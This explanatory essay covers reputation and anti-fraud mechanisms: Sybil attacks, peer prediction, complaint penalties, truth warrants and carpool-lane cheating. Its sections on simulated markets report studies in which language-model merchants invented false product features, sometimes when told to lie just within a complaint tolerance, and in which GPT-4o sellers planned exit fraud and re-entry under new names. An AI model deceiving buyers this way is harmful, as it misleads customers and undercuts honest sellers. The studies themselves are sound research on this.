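A score is *symmetric* if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the participants are. The plain average and PageRank are both symmetric. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proved that no symmetric score can resist Sybil attacks unless it is trivial, such as one that ranks everybody equally.

The proof relies on an attacker being able to copy the whole network. Suppose Bob has the highest score among 100 members. The attacker creates 100 fake members who rate each other exactly as the real ones do. The fake Bob now has the same pattern of ratings as the real Bob, so a symmetric formula has to give both the same score. The attacker therefore controls an identity that ties for first place without earning it.

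An attacker doesn't always need to copy a whole network. Loiseau (2016), in the lecture slides *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem: no symmetric ranking is safe even if each attacker can add only one identity.

The theorem doesn't apply to EigenTrust because a fake Bob can copy Bob's ratings but not his place on the list of trusted members. EigenTrust can still be gamed, as the ring's 22% shows. Some other asymmetric scores have stronger guarantees.

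One of them, *max-flow*, treats trust as water flowing through pipes from a trusted member. A participant's score is the most water that can reach her. If the pipes leading to an attacker can carry 3 units in total, none of the fake identities she connects through her own can score more than 3.

However, each of 100 fake identities can score 3. If members do favours for anyone with a score of 3, the attacker can collect 100 times as many favours as with one identity. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, therefore argue that designers should compare the combined gains of an attacker's identities with what the attacker contributed, a test that max-flow fails.

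An attacker can also lower a rival's score. Suppose the attacker has a score of 3 and the rival has a score of 4, with 2 units coming directly from the trusted member and 2 through the attacker. If the attacker stops passing trust on, the rival drops to 2 and ranks below the attacker. Loiseau therefore says that max-flow protects scores but not rankings, although Stannat and colleagues describe it as protecting both.

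*PathRank* avoids this problem by scoring each participant on the single strongest chain of trust that leads to her. Anyone whose best chain runs through the attacker already ranks below the attacker, so the attacker gains nothing by breaking the chain. But PathRank ignores most of the evidence, so a hundred more satisfied customers don't raise a seller's score unless one of them provides a stronger chain.

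### A guarantee for honest users in a dishonest crowd

Christiano's *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014) presents a protocol for deciding whether two users should deal with each other. The protocol doesn't try to give everyone an accurate score, but it limits how much honest users can lose even if most of the others are manipulators working together.

His main example is a community where people do each other favours. A favour lowers the giver's utility by 1 and raises the recipient's by slightly more than 1 on average, but it is sometimes worth nothing. When that happens, the recipient can't tell whether she was unlucky or the giver only pretended to help, and others can't tell whether a recipient who complains is lying.

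The best outcome for honest users would be to deal with all of each other and nobody else, but they don't know who is honest. Christiano proves that his protocol gets them close to this outcome. Their combined payoff is at least

OPT − O(ρ × ∛(NT²))

where OPT is what they would have earned by dealing only with each other, N is the number of users, T is the number of proposed dealings, and ρ is the most that anyone can gain or lose in one dealing. The O means "up to a constant factor".

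If everyone has eight times as many dealings, honest users' maximum loss only quadruples, so the maximum loss per dealing halves. The loss per honest user depends on the share of honest users but not on the community's size. The guarantee also covers every group that follows the protocol, so people with incompatible tastes can use the same system.

The protocol starts by allowing all pairs of users to deal with each other. After each deal, the users report how it went, and a learning algorithm adjusts the probability of letting any given pair deal again. In the favours example, a digital currency tracks who owes the community favours, which stops people from taking help indefinitely without giving any.

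Honest users can't avoid some losses, because they have to deal with manipulators to identify them. Christiano proves that under any protocol, honest users' combined losses can grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of dealings per user.

He called the protocol "far from practical", for several reasons:

- The worst-case guarantee could require tens of thousands of dealings per user before it becomes useful. Christiano thought that better mathematics might reduce this to hundreds.
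- A central computer has to solve a large optimisation problem, and the protocol handles dealings one at a time. In a real market, many take place before anyone has reported on the previous ones.
- The protocol can tell a buyer whether to deal with a particular seller, but not which of several hundred sellers is best.
- It assumes that identities are verifiable. Each fake identity can do only limited damage, but the limit is too high to discourage someone who can create thousands. Christiano suggests requiring a deposit from new users.

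*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (2016), the conference version, compares the way existing reputation systems were protected to cryptography before the field had a theory. Operators relied on secret algorithms, low stakes and outside information about who was malicious. A proof makes the assumptions explicit, which helps an auditor even if nobody runs the protocol.

The influence limiter, which Resnick and Sami proposed in 2007, also has a proven limit on the damage from fake identities. Christiano says such designs can give tighter limits than his, but only where the same raters give someone useful advice on many different decisions. A film-rating site might meet that condition, but a market where each buyer gets advice from strangers probably wouldn't.

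Christiano's protocol also assumes that honest users report truthfully, although they could gain by reporting each dealing as slightly worse than it was. He acknowledges this and shows that, in general, no protocol can offer the same guarantee and also make perfect honesty the best strategy.

### Why raters lie or stay silent

Many raters, such as traders who both buy and sell, want accurate information about others and a high score for themselves. Naghizadeh and Liu (2013) model such participants in *Perceptions and Truth* and find that a simple system of rewards and penalties can both get them to take part and make the scores more accurate, even if their reports aren't entirely truthful.

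The formula for combining ratings can itself reward lying. According to Loiseau, if a score is symmetric and extra praise never lowers anyone's rank, a participant can sometimes move up by misreporting her opinion of others. PageRank has this weakness, but PathRank doesn't.

Even people with no reason to lie may not bother to report. In the research on Amazon that Jurca and Faltings cite, people with moderate opinions seemed least likely to leave a rating. If honest people stay silent, each false rating has more influence, so paying for reports could help even where few people lie. But a flat payment rewards careless and false reports as much as honest ones.

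### Peer prediction

A site usually can't check whether a rater is telling the truth, but it can use *peer prediction*, which means paying her according to how well her report predicts another rater's.

In an example by Jurca and Faltings, Alice hires a plumber called Bob. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of their customers and bad ones satisfy 15%. Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that Bob is good, so she expects good service with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 75%.

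If Bob does good work, the chance that he is a good plumber rises to 0.72 / 0.75 = 96%, and Alice thinks that another customer has an 87% chance of being satisfied. If he does bad work, these chances fall to 32% and 39%.

The site then compares Alice's report with another customer's. It pays her $1.54 if both say "good", $2.62 if both say "bad", and nothing if they disagree. If the other customer is honest, Alice can expect:

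| Bob's work | Alice reports "good" | Alice reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.87 × $1.54 = $1.34 | 0.13 × $2.62 = $0.34 |
| Bad | 0.39 × $1.54 = $0.60 | 0.61 × $2.62 = $1.60 |

In both cases she earns $1 more by telling the truth. The other customer is in the same position, so honest reporting is an *equilibrium*, meaning nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

Paying the same amount for every match sometimes rewards lying. Loiseau gives an example in which good and bad products are equally common, good ones satisfy 85% of buyers, and bad ones satisfy 45%. A buyer who has a bad experience should still expect a 54% chance that the next buyer will be satisfied, so if all matches paid the same, she would earn more on average by falsely reporting a good experience. The site therefore has to pay more for matches on the rarer report, which is why "bad" pays more than "good" in the plumber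 example.

### When raters agree to lie

Honest reporting is one equilibrium, but there are others. If all of Bob's other customers always report "bad", Alice's best response is to report "bad" too. Everyone then gets $2.62 per report, while honest customers average only about $1.41. If everyone always reports "good", they each get $1.54, which is also more than honesty pays. Customers could learn which lie pays best from a single post on a public forum.

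Liars can agree perfectly, but honest raters will sometimes disagree because even good plumbers sometimes do bad work. Jurca and Faltings solve this problem by comparing each report with several others and paying nothing for unanimous agreement. A rater gets a substantial payment only if all but one of the others agree with her. If the others are unanimous, a rater who contradicts them gets a very small payment. This takes at least four raters, including the one the site is paying.

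For four of Bob's customers, a site could pay $6.30 for "good" when exactly two of the other three say "good", and $12.40 for "bad" when exactly two of the other three say "bad". Those amounts still make honesty at least $1 better than lying, as long as the others are honest. If everyone always gives the same report, they all get nothing, and any one of them could gain a little by reporting differently. It also doesn't work for everyone to report the opposite of the truth, because a customer who got bad service would do slightly better by saying so.

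Protecting against this kind of collusion raises the site's cost per honest report by about 30%, from $1.41 to about $1.83. The protection works only against groups whose members all follow the same simple plan and can't share their earnings. Jurca and Faltings also design payments for groups that assign different lies to different members, and for a single person who controls some of the accounts. If one person controls every account, no payment scheme can work, because she will choose whichever set of reports pays most in total.

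Outside bribes are a more serious problem for a site like Amazon. In the plumber example, honesty pays only $1 more than lying, but a seller might refund a $24 product in return for five stars. To match that refund, the site would have to multiply its payments by 24. It would then pay about $34 per honest report, more than the product costs, even without the protection against collusion. Peer prediction therefore seems better suited to getting careful reports from people with little at stake than to countering sellers' bribes.

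The method also requires the site to know roughly what raters believe about, for example, how common good plumbers are and how often they satisfy customers. If the site's estimates are wrong, the payments may reward the wrong report.

### Sellers who treat customers differently

Peer prediction works because one customer's experience helps predict another's. That assumption is reasonable for a charger or an automated service, which is much the same for everyone. But it fails for a seller who is honest about $2 postcards and cheats on $500 cameras. A cheated buyer may reasonably expect most other buyers to be satisfied, and the payments may then reward her for reporting that she was satisfied too.

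*Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Jurca and Faltings, 2011) proposes a different arrangement for services that people use repeatedly, such as barbers and couriers. Before asking the customer for feedback, the site lets the seller admit that something went wrong and refund the money. If the seller claims the service was good and the customer disagrees, one of them must be lying. The site can't tell which, so it publishes the complaint, which harms the seller, and charges the customer a small fine.

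A seller who depends on repeat business loses income when customers leave, so he has a reason to do good work and admit his failures. But customers who have nowhere better to go may put up with some cheating, and the fine discourages them from reporting it. A customer can stop the cheating by complaining every time he cheats her, and paying the fine each time, until the seller realises that she will always complain.

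## Penalising false claims without punishing honest sellers

Some buyers complain because the seller lied, and others because they misread the listing or the parcel was damaged in the post. A platform usually can't check which complaints are justified. If it penalises sellers for every complaint, it punishes honest sellers for other people's mistakes, but if it ignores complaints, sellers can lie without being penalised.

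### Why a flat penalty hurts honest sellers

Suppose a seller's reputation r runs from 0 to 1, and the site displays it as zero to five stars. Each round, the reputation recovers a tenth of the distance to 1 and loses half the complaint rate:

new r = r + 0.1 × (1 − r) − 0.5 × complaint rate

If 6% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, an honest seller loses 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03 per round. Her reputation settles where recovery equals this loss, so 0.1 × (1 − r) = 0.03 and r = 0.7. She has 3.5 stars even though she has never misled anyone, and a buyer who ignores sellers below 4.8 will never look at her listings.

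Suppose another seller misleads 40% of his buyers, and half of those complain. If 6% of the buyers he didn't mislead also complain by mistake, his complaint rate is 23.6%, and his reputation falls to zero. Reducing the penalty strength from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise the honest seller to 4.7 stars, but the liar would have 3.8. No single strength both spares the honest seller and stops the liar, because the penalty starts with the first complaint.

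### A penalty that forgives ordinary mistakes

In July 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed a penalty called CARP, short for Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty:

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the seller's complaint rate and c is the basic strength of the penalty. The platform penalises only the part of D above a tolerance τ. The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty more severe for sellers with better reputations.

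With a tolerance of 9%, the honest seller is not penalised for her 6% complaint rate. The table shows where the two sellers end up if their complaint rates stay the same and λ is 3.6, the value that Yang and colleagues use.

| Penalty | Honest seller | Lying seller |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, strength 0.5 | 3.5 stars | 0 stars |
| Flat, strength 0.1 | 4.7 stars | 3.8 stars |
| CARP, strength 0.5 | 5 stars | 0.4 stars |

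To set the tolerance, the platform needs to know how often satisfied buyers complain. It can estimate this from the sellers with the fewest complaints, who are probably honest, and add a margin. In the example, the margin is half of the 6%. This works only if enough sellers are close to honest. If 95 out of 100 sellers lied as often as the one above, the tenth-lowest complaint rate would belong to a liar, so the platform would set the tolerance at about 35% and all the liars would escape the penalty.

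The extra severity for well-rated sellers is meant to make up for buyers scrutinising a trusted seller's claims less, and so complaining less often when those claims are false. If 92% of misled buyers complained about a seller with no stars but only 20% complained about one with five, λ would be 0.92 / 0.20 − 1 = 3.6. The platform can't measure these rates from complaints, because it doesn't know which buyers were misled. Yang and colleagues therefore make an assumption about how quickly complaints fall as reputation rises. An auditor could replace this assumption with data by making test purchases.

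Even with the right value of λ, the tolerance favours dishonest sellers whom buyers trust. If 20% of a five-star seller's misled buyers complain, he can mislead 21% of his buyers before his complaint rate reaches 9%. A seller with no stars, whose misled buyers complain 92% of the time, can mislead only 3.5%. The severity factor doesn't help, because the excess it multiplies is zero.

Small honest sellers have the opposite problem, because chance affects their complaint rates more. With 20 sales in a round, two mistaken complaints make a rate of 10%, which is above the tolerance. For a seller of this size with an average rate of 6%, this happens in about a third of rounds. A seller with the same average and 1,000 sales would almost never go above 9%, and would exceed 8% in less than 1% of rounds. A platform could therefore give small sellers a wider tolerance and large ones a narrower one,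 which would also reduce how much a large seller can cheat without being penalised.

CARP also assumes that false complaints are honest mistakes. Suppose a rival adds ten false complaints to a five-star seller's usual six per 100 sales. The seller's complaint rate rises to about 16%, and with a strength of 0.5, she loses 0.8 stars in one round. Without the severity factor, she would lose 0.2. The severity factor helps catch trusted liars, but it also makes trusted sellers better targets for the false complaints in the attack catalogue.

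### CARP in a market of AI merchants

Yang and colleagues tested CARP in simulated markets with 30 merchants, using product records from real brand catalogues. Before writing its listing, each merchant saw its rivals' listings and some of its own product's true attributes. The researchers could check every claim against the full record, but the penalty depended only on complaints. A formula generated those complaints, so the test can't show how real customers would behave.

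The researchers tried six wordings of the instruction to be honest, including a polite request, a strict rule and an appeal to ethics. None worked reliably, so the merchants' invention rates of 63% to 80% weren't the result of one bad wording. A warning that false claims would lead to complaints and a worse reputation helped most, but only with the two closed models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which still invented 48% and 43% of the attributes they added. The two open models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, stayed at 81% and 72%.

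These rates partly reflect the prompts. One told merchants that their only objective was to beat competitors on attractiveness. Another told them to "Ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could easily take to include the honesty instruction. The results show that a stronger instruction to sell can override a request for honesty, but not how often merchants would lie under more ordinary instructions.

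When the researchers showed language-model buyers an honest listing and one with invented features for the same product, the models chose the false listing at least 80% of the time, and usually over 90%. They weren't necessarily being gullible, since a buyer who can't check either listing has good reason to prefer the one that promises more.

Under CARP, honest sellers kept all their sales. They kept 91% under a flat penalty and 96% under each of three established methods, including one based on the beta formula. CARP without its tolerance was the worst for them, at 89%, because the extra severity then applied to mistaken complaints too. For all four models, CARP also had the lowest combined total of misled buyers and lost honest sales. That total treats misleading 1% of buyers as equal to a loss of 1% of honest sales, which a platform might not want to do.

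### Do the merchants become honest?

A penalty can protect buyers even if a dishonest seller keeps lying, because a low rating reduces that seller's sales. It protects buyers better if it persuades the seller to stop. Yang and colleagues found that the merchants they studied hardly ever worked out on their own that they were being penalised for lying.

They compared merchants under no penalty with merchants under CARP. To separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the note sent when a merchant's rating fell, they instead sent some merchants a neutral note asking them to review their wording and workflow. The real note attributed the fall to whatever the merchant had changed in its last listing and included the instruction "Reverse that specific change this round."

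CARP with the neutral note barely changed how much merchants invented. With the real note, invention fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two open models, and by 17 and 34 points in the two closed models, which had invented less to begin with. The effect wore off when merchants' ratings recovered and they started inventing attributes again. Keeping the note in view for the rest of the run made the improvement last, and the open models then invented only 16% and 20% of the attributes they added.

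Simply explaining the rule was much less effective. Some merchants read in every round that claims they couldn't back up would lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer buyers. They often mentioned this in their reasoning but still invented about half of the attributes they added.

Yang and colleagues describe the merchants' restraint as self-interest rather than obedience, because the note never mentions honesty. But the note includes an instruction to undo the last change, which was often a false claim, so the merchants may have been following that instruction. Sending the same note to merchants whose ratings hadn't fallen would be one way to test this.

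A platform could notify a seller that, say, complaints rose after "waterproof" appeared in the listing, but it can't insert that note into the prompt of the seller's own agent. Whether the agent acts on the notice depends on the seller, so a platform shouldn't count on a penalty alone to teach honesty.

The researchers also told some merchants that the platform tolerates a few complaints and that the best strategy was to lie just enough to stay within the limit, but didn't tell them what the limit was. The merchants exceeded it, inventing 47% to 77% of the attributes they added, and their ratings collapsed. A merchant that lied exactly up to the limit would have misled only 2.3% of buyers in the standard setting, but without any penalty. That figure rises to 8.8% if misled buyers complain only 30% of the time, and to 12.5% if 20% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake. All four models date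 from 2024 or 2025, and a newer model with more rounds to experiment might find the limit.

### Staking money on a claim

A *warrant* is a deposit that a seller posts behind a claim and loses if someone shows that the claim is false. A buyer who thinks the claim is false can pay a small fee to challenge it. She receives the deposit if she is right, and the seller gets it back if the claim is true.

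A warrant covers one claim about one product, unlike the deposits in the comparison of remedies for fake identities, which cover a participant's conduct in general. A seller therefore can't escape it by returning under a new name. It also meets Spence's test for a useful signal, because an honest seller loses little more than the use of the money for a while, but a liar can lose the whole deposit.

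Lei and colleagues added warrants to TruthMarketTwin, their simulated market. There, a seller who lies about quality earns $6 per sale instead of $4, because low-quality goods cost $2 to make and high-quality ones cost $4. The deposit behind a high-quality claim is $8, so a liar who loses it loses $2 overall ($6 − $8 = −$2).

If buyers successfully challenge a share p of false warranted claims, lying earns an average of

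6 − 8p

This is less than the $4 from an honest high-quality sale once p is above 1/4. More generally, the deposit must exceed the money saved by cheating divided by the chance of a successful challenge. Cheating saves $2 here, so if buyers successfully challenged only one false claim in ten, the deposit would have to be more than $20.

The 1/4 threshold applies only to a seller who could make the same number of high-quality goods instead. A seller who can make only low-quality goods earns $1 from an honest sale, so lying is more profitable until buyers challenge 62.5% of false claims. The simulation also capped each seller's production spending at $18 per round, enough for nine low-quality items or four high-quality ones. Selling nine low-quality items as high-quality earns $54 − $72p, where p is the share of false claims that buyers challenge, while four honest high-quality sales earn $16.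 The threshold for a seller choosing between these options is about 53%, if the deposits don't come out of the same $18.

Cheated buyers have a good reason to challenge, because a challenge costs $1 and wins $8, which turns their $4 loss into a $3 gain. An honest high-quality purchase would have gained them $4.

### What happened with and without warrants

Each simulated market had ten sellers and ten buyers, all played by GPT-4o, and lasted ten rounds. Lei and colleagues ran each version five times.

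The sellers' stated plans for exit fraud and re-entry came from the market with ratings alone, and the questions led sellers towards these answers. In the final-round question, sellers had to imagine that the market was about to close and their reputation would be deleted. The premise of the re-entry question was that they had many bad reviews because of their "past fraudulent behavior", whether or not that was true. Sellers actually re-entered about 11 times per run, out of 100 opportunities to act (or fewer opportunities, if re-entry wasn't available in the early rounds).

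A separate comparison measured what sellers did with and without warrants. These are averages per run:

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| False sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' gain | $776 | $1,485 |

False sales fell from 13% of the total to 3%. But less cheating explains only $127 of the $709 increase in buyers' gains. Most of the rest came from honest high-quality sales, which rose from 216 to 365 per run. Sellers with warrants used more of their production budgets and made better goods.

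It is less clear whether the deposits themselves caused this. The profits and gains in the table match what the sales would have produced if no seller had lost a deposit, so either no buyer won a challenge or the totals leave deposits out. If no buyer won, the remaining false claims either had no warrant behind them or went unchallenged, and any deterrence came only from the threat of losing a deposit.

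Sellers didn't need a warrant to make a sale either, because buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, whatever the seller's rating. Lei and colleagues point out that a purely self-interested seller in such a market would lie about every product and never warrant a lie. Even without warrants, GPT-4o lied much less than that. The experiment therefore shows how one model responded to a market whose rules included warrants, but it doesn't show that warrants make lying unprofitable.

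In theory, warrants work better when buyers refuse to pay for high quality without one, because a liar then can't make a sale without risking the deposit. Honest sellers post warrants, buyers challenge any that prove false, and nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Unlike a reputation, the deposit works as well in the last round as in the first.

### Pressure, price wars and sellers who talk

Lei and colleagues also tested sellers under financial pressure. They let sellers send each other messages and started the conversation with bad news about platform fees, a price war or an urgent loan payment. The average number of false sales per run was:

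| Bad news | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Warrants gave little protection in the price war. The platform fixed all prices in the simulation, so sellers were responding to the message about a price war, not to a change in their margins. The simulation therefore didn't test Lei and colleagues' suggestion that shrinking margins make honesty less attractive. A real price war might affect sellers more, since it would reduce the profit from honest sales.

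The ratings-only column is also surprising, because sellers under pressure and without warrants made far fewer false sales than the 45.8 in the original market. The drop is bigger than the one warrants produced there. Talking to each other may have made sellers more honest, but nobody tested messages without bad news. The study is also inconsistent about whether sellers in the original market could talk, so this may not have been the difference. Warrants raised sellers' profits by only 2% to 6% in the markets under pressure, compared with 32% in the original one.

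The results vary a lot, and each condition had only five runs. False sales in the original ratings-only market had a standard deviation of 21.5, almost half the average. In the part of the study that asked about plans, sellers in a ratings-only market listed about 132 false items per run, nearly three times the 45.8 in the comparison. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size could be very different with a newer model or with buyers who can't afford everything.

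### An experiment with human buyers

The simulation came after an experiment with 250 people as buyers. *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) reports that staking money on claims limited deception. An April 2025 draft, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces*, has more detail.

Half the participants shopped in a market with ratings and half in one that also had warrants. In each of up to seven rounds, a participant saw seven products from seven automated sellers and could buy up to three. Lei and colleagues describe the sellers as language models, but in the draft the sellers follow scripts. One seller was always honest, one always cheated, and another sold good products for two rounds before switching to bad ones. Sellers could change their brand name for free, which erased their record.

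High-quality products were worth $14 to buyers and low-quality ones $6. Both sold for $10, or $12 with a warrant, so an honest seller earned $2 more per sale by posting a warrant. A seller who cheated earned $8 without a warrant, but only $2 with one after losing the $8 deposit.

Buyers valued the warrants, even at a 20% higher price. The draft's estimates imply that sellers with a net rating of zero sold an average of 0.37 units per round in the ordinary market. In the market with warrants, they sold 0.49 units if they posted a warrant and 0.19 if they didn't. Warranted products also first sold sooner, in round 3.2 on average, compared with 5.1 in the ordinary market and 6.6 for unwarranted products in the market with warrants. This could help honest newcomers, who have no ratings to show.

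Warrants may also hurt honest sellers who can't afford a deposit. In the same figures, unwarranted products sold only about half as well as products in the ordinary market, perhaps because buyers take the lack of a warrant as a bad sign once some products carry one, which resembles the mistrust effect. A platform could reduce this harm by lending newcomers the deposit or letting them stake part of their payment from the sale.

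The draft describes warrants as nearly twice as effective as ratings because a warrant raised sales by 0.31 units, compared with 0.16 for one unit of net rating. But this comparison depends on how the researchers measured ratings, since a rating can rise by many units while a seller either has a warrant or doesn't.

Buyers as a group were worse off in the market with warrants. They paid more for warranted products but had no more money to spend, and total sales were 11.4% lower. Some also wasted money by challenging true claims. A platform could avoid the first problem by not setting a higher price for warranted products, but sellers would then have less reason to post a warrant.

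The draft reports fewer false claims with warrants but notes that this result still needs statistical testing. The sellers were also scripted, so the experiment can't show how real sellers would respond to the risk of losing a deposit. It is therefore better evidence that people prefer products with warrants than that warrants make sellers honest.

### Who decides whether a claim was false?

A warrant requires someone to judge whether a particular claim was true, which CARP does not. In the experiment with human buyers, a perfect judge settled every challenge. A real platform would need staff, outside experts or a jury of users, all of whom make mistakes.

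These mistakes can make it profitable to challenge honest sellers. With a $1 fee and an $8 deposit, a buyer gains by challenging a true claim if the judge wrongly sides with her more than one time in eight. With a $20 deposit, the threshold falls to one time in twenty. To prevent this, the fee as a share of the deposit has to be higher than the judge's error rate.

*100% Guaranteed (Not a Guarantee)* (Harper and Bambauer, 2026) discusses a proposal by the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Michael Gilbert to charge buyers a fee to challenge a claim, set at a single-digit percentage of the deposit, with a minimum. A higher fee deters more baseless challenges but also discourages justified ones. Refunding the fee to buyers who win would make a higher fee easier to accept, though an honest buyer would still lose it if the judge wrongly ruled against her.

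Even with a perfect judge, honest sellers will sometimes lose deposits because they make mistakes. If 2% of a seller's goods are faulty and every affected buyer challenges, an $8 deposit costs her an average of 16 cents per sale, a small part of her $4 profit. A cheat who loses the deposit on every sale can't stay in business. Honest sellers can also reduce their losses by checking their goods more carefully.

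Warrants work well for claims that a simple test can settle, such as whether a charger is waterproof or delivers the advertised power. They work less well for claims like "excellent service", because a judge would have little evidence to assess them. For those, a platform has to rely on ratings and complaints, and tolerate some mistakes.

A false claim can also do more damage with a warrant than without one. *Truth warrants*, a Boston University dissertation on social media posts, found that warrants improved the quality of the news people shared and made news seem more accurate to them. But Harper and Bambauer point out that people may also believe a false warranted claim until someone challenges it. A liar who expects few challenges could risk the deposit to make a false claim more convincing. Platforms should therefore test some warranted claims themselves, especially for products such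 as smoke alarms, where a buyer may not discover the lie until it is too late to challenge it.

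## Checking priority that drivers claim for themselves

Counting heads would settle a carpool claim, but cars on an express lane pass at highway speed, so most operators check only a few.

An express lane runs beside free lanes and charges solo drivers a toll that rises as the lane fills, so that some of them stay out and traffic in the lane keeps moving. In California, drivers on the 110 Freeway in Los Angeles and Highway 101 in San Mateo County claim the carpool discount with a switch on their toll tag. On the 91 Express Lanes in Riverside County, they claim it by driving through a lane marked for cars with three or more people. In Minnesota, carpoolers don't have to declare anything, and only solo drivers need a tag.

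Automatic checks can make lying safer than other ways of cheating if they don't test the claim itself. According to Bay Area FasTrak's *Enforcement in Express Lanes*, roadside cameras photograph the plate of any car without a valid tag, and the owner gets a bill with a penalty. Only the highway patrol checks how many people are in the car, so no automatic check catches a lone driver who sets a valid tag to 3+, the setting for three or more people.

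### How many drivers cheat

In 2017, workers for Metro, the Los Angeles transport agency, stood on overpasses, counted the people in each car and compared the number with the setting on the car's toll tag. They found that 25% to 30% of drivers in the toll lanes were alone and not paying, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bad traffic in L.A.'s toll lanes?* Most of these drivers had set their tags to carpool. That count is a poor guide to today's rate, because Metro ExpressLanes' *Occupancy Detection System* announced tests of passenger-counting cameras for June 2020.

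Other agencies report false claims as a share of carpool claims, which gives a much higher number for the same amount of cheating. On the 91, a June 2024 staff report published with *Road Pavement Analysis Procurement for I-15 and SR 91 Express Lanes*, from the county's transportation commission (RCTC), lists westbound traffic for each hour from 4 to 11 a.m. In total, 1,430 of the 3,590 carpool claims were false, which is 40% of the claims but only 8.5% of all 16,850 vehicles. The false share is close to 40% in every hour, so staff may have applied one estimated rate instead of measuring each hour.

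San Bernardino County found a similar rate in its audits on Interstate 10. More than 40% of drivers who claimed three or more occupants weren't eligible, according to SBCTA's *New Technology Introduced on Interstate 10 Express Lanes* (2026).

Highway 101 has many declared carpools, but nobody has verified how many are real. Cartwright's *Cheating brazen in new toll lanes* reports that 46% of drivers declared two passengers, which made their trips free. The program's director told the county's transportation board she wasn't sure that everyone was telling the truth. Police stops can't establish how many declarations are false, because officers choose cars that look suspicious. About 72% of 971 recent stops and other police contacts on Highway 101 led to an occupancy citation, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. On another set of Bay Area lanes, only 29% of 914 contacts did in late 2023,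 according to MTC's *Q4 2023 BAIFA Express Lanes Performance Report* (2024). The higher rate on Highway 101 could reflect more cheating or better-chosen stops.

Minnesota counts vehicles in its express toll lanes that have neither a passenger nor a tag. Their drivers haven't made a false declaration, since the state doesn't ask for one. These vehicles made up 29% of the total in fiscal 2024 and nearly half in the latest quarterly report, according to Axios' *In Minnesota's express toll lanes, scofflaws nearly outnumber E-ZPasses* (May 2026). The state transportation department, MnDOT, reports 41% on its *Enforcement* page.

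Even a roadside count can mistake honest drivers for cheats. In one hour in September 2011, observers in Alameda County, east of San Francisco, counted 1,153 vehicles in an express lane. Alameda CTC's *Enforcement* (2011) puts violations at 135, the number left after subtracting 639 observed carpools and 379 valid tag readings. In test runs, the equipment read tags correctly 95% of the time. If it did equally well that morning, it missed about 20 paying cars, or 15% of the supposed violators. The observers may also have missed babies in back seats or passengers behind tinted windows.

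### What honest drivers lose

Drivers who falsely claim to be carpooling take up space in the lane but don't pay the toll, so it gives them no reason to leave. The toll can therefore clear the lane only by deterring drivers who do pay it.

RCTC estimated that traffic on the 91 would flow properly in the busiest hours with about 250 fewer vehicles. Between 5 and 6 a.m., 2,040 of the 3,010 vehicles paid the toll, so a higher toll would have to drive away 12% of the payers. Removing the 320 false carpools would be enough without driving away any payers. Between 8 and 9 a.m. there were only 160 false carpools, so removing them all wouldn't be enough. Real carpools and zero-emission cars also travelled free, so a higher toll wouldn't deter them either. By then the top toll had risen from $20.45 to $23 without reducing congestion.

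In Los Angeles, the toll often reached its ceiling of $1.90 a mile while the lane stayed congested. Metro then closed the lane to paying solo drivers until speeds recovered, for a total of 352 hours in one fiscal year. Solo drivers who had set their tags to carpool could still use the lane. Even with the closures, speeds on one stretch of the 110 fell as low as 30 mph. The ceiling has since risen to $3.20 a mile, a change Metro ExpressLanes announced for March 2026, but growing demand could explain the increase without any rise in cheating.

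Cheating does less harm where the lane has room to spare. MnDOT's *Use and performance* page, which uses the 29% violation rate, reports that traffic in the lanes stays above 45 mph about 98% of the time. In those conditions, violators mostly cost the state revenue, but they also make paying look foolish. One Minnesota tag holder complained to Axios that there seemed to be no penalty for not paying. If enough payers reach the same conclusion, cheating will spread. The rise in the state's violation rate is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

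False declarations can also mislead planners. San Mateo County is using a study of its lanes to decide whether to build more. One local councilman wants the data reanalysed on the assumption that some declared carpoolers were driving alone.

### How many lies an operator has to catch

Suppose lying saves a driver $5 and the fine is $500. If the operator catches a share p of lies, the average fine per lie is $500p, which is more than the driver saves only if p is above 1%. In general, for lying to lose money on average, the share of lies caught has to be greater than the saving divided by the fine.

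If solo drivers can pay a toll to use the lane, a driver can gain at most the toll by lying. Someone who values the faster trip at $3 wouldn't pay a $5 toll, so that driver gains only $3 by lying. This limit disappears when the operator closes the lane to solo drivers, because they can no longer buy the faster trip.

| Lane | Toll avoided | Cost if caught | Share of lies to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
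| Example | $5 | $500 | 1% |
| Minnesota, average toll | $1.17 | $300 | 0.4% |
| Minnesota, highest toll | $8 | $300 | 2.7% |
| 91 cameras, low toll | $5 | $5 toll + $5 fee | 50% |
| 91 cameras, highest toll in 2024 | $23 | $23 toll + $5 fee | 82% |

Minnesota catches far less than 0.4% of violations. In 2024, about 11,000 drivers a day broke the express-lane rules, which comes to 2.75 million violations over 250 working days. Troopers issued 1,680 citations for express-lane violations in 2025, or about one for every 1,600 violations at the 2024 rate. Even if every citation carried a $300 fine, the highest in any county, the average fine per violation would be 18 cents. Troopers would have to issue more than six times as many citations to make cheating unprofitable at the average toll, and more than 40 times as many at the highest toll.

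These figures leave out the unpleasantness of a police stop, which probably deters some people more than the fine. Drivers also don't know the true odds of being caught, though regular commuters can learn them by cheating and seeing what happens.

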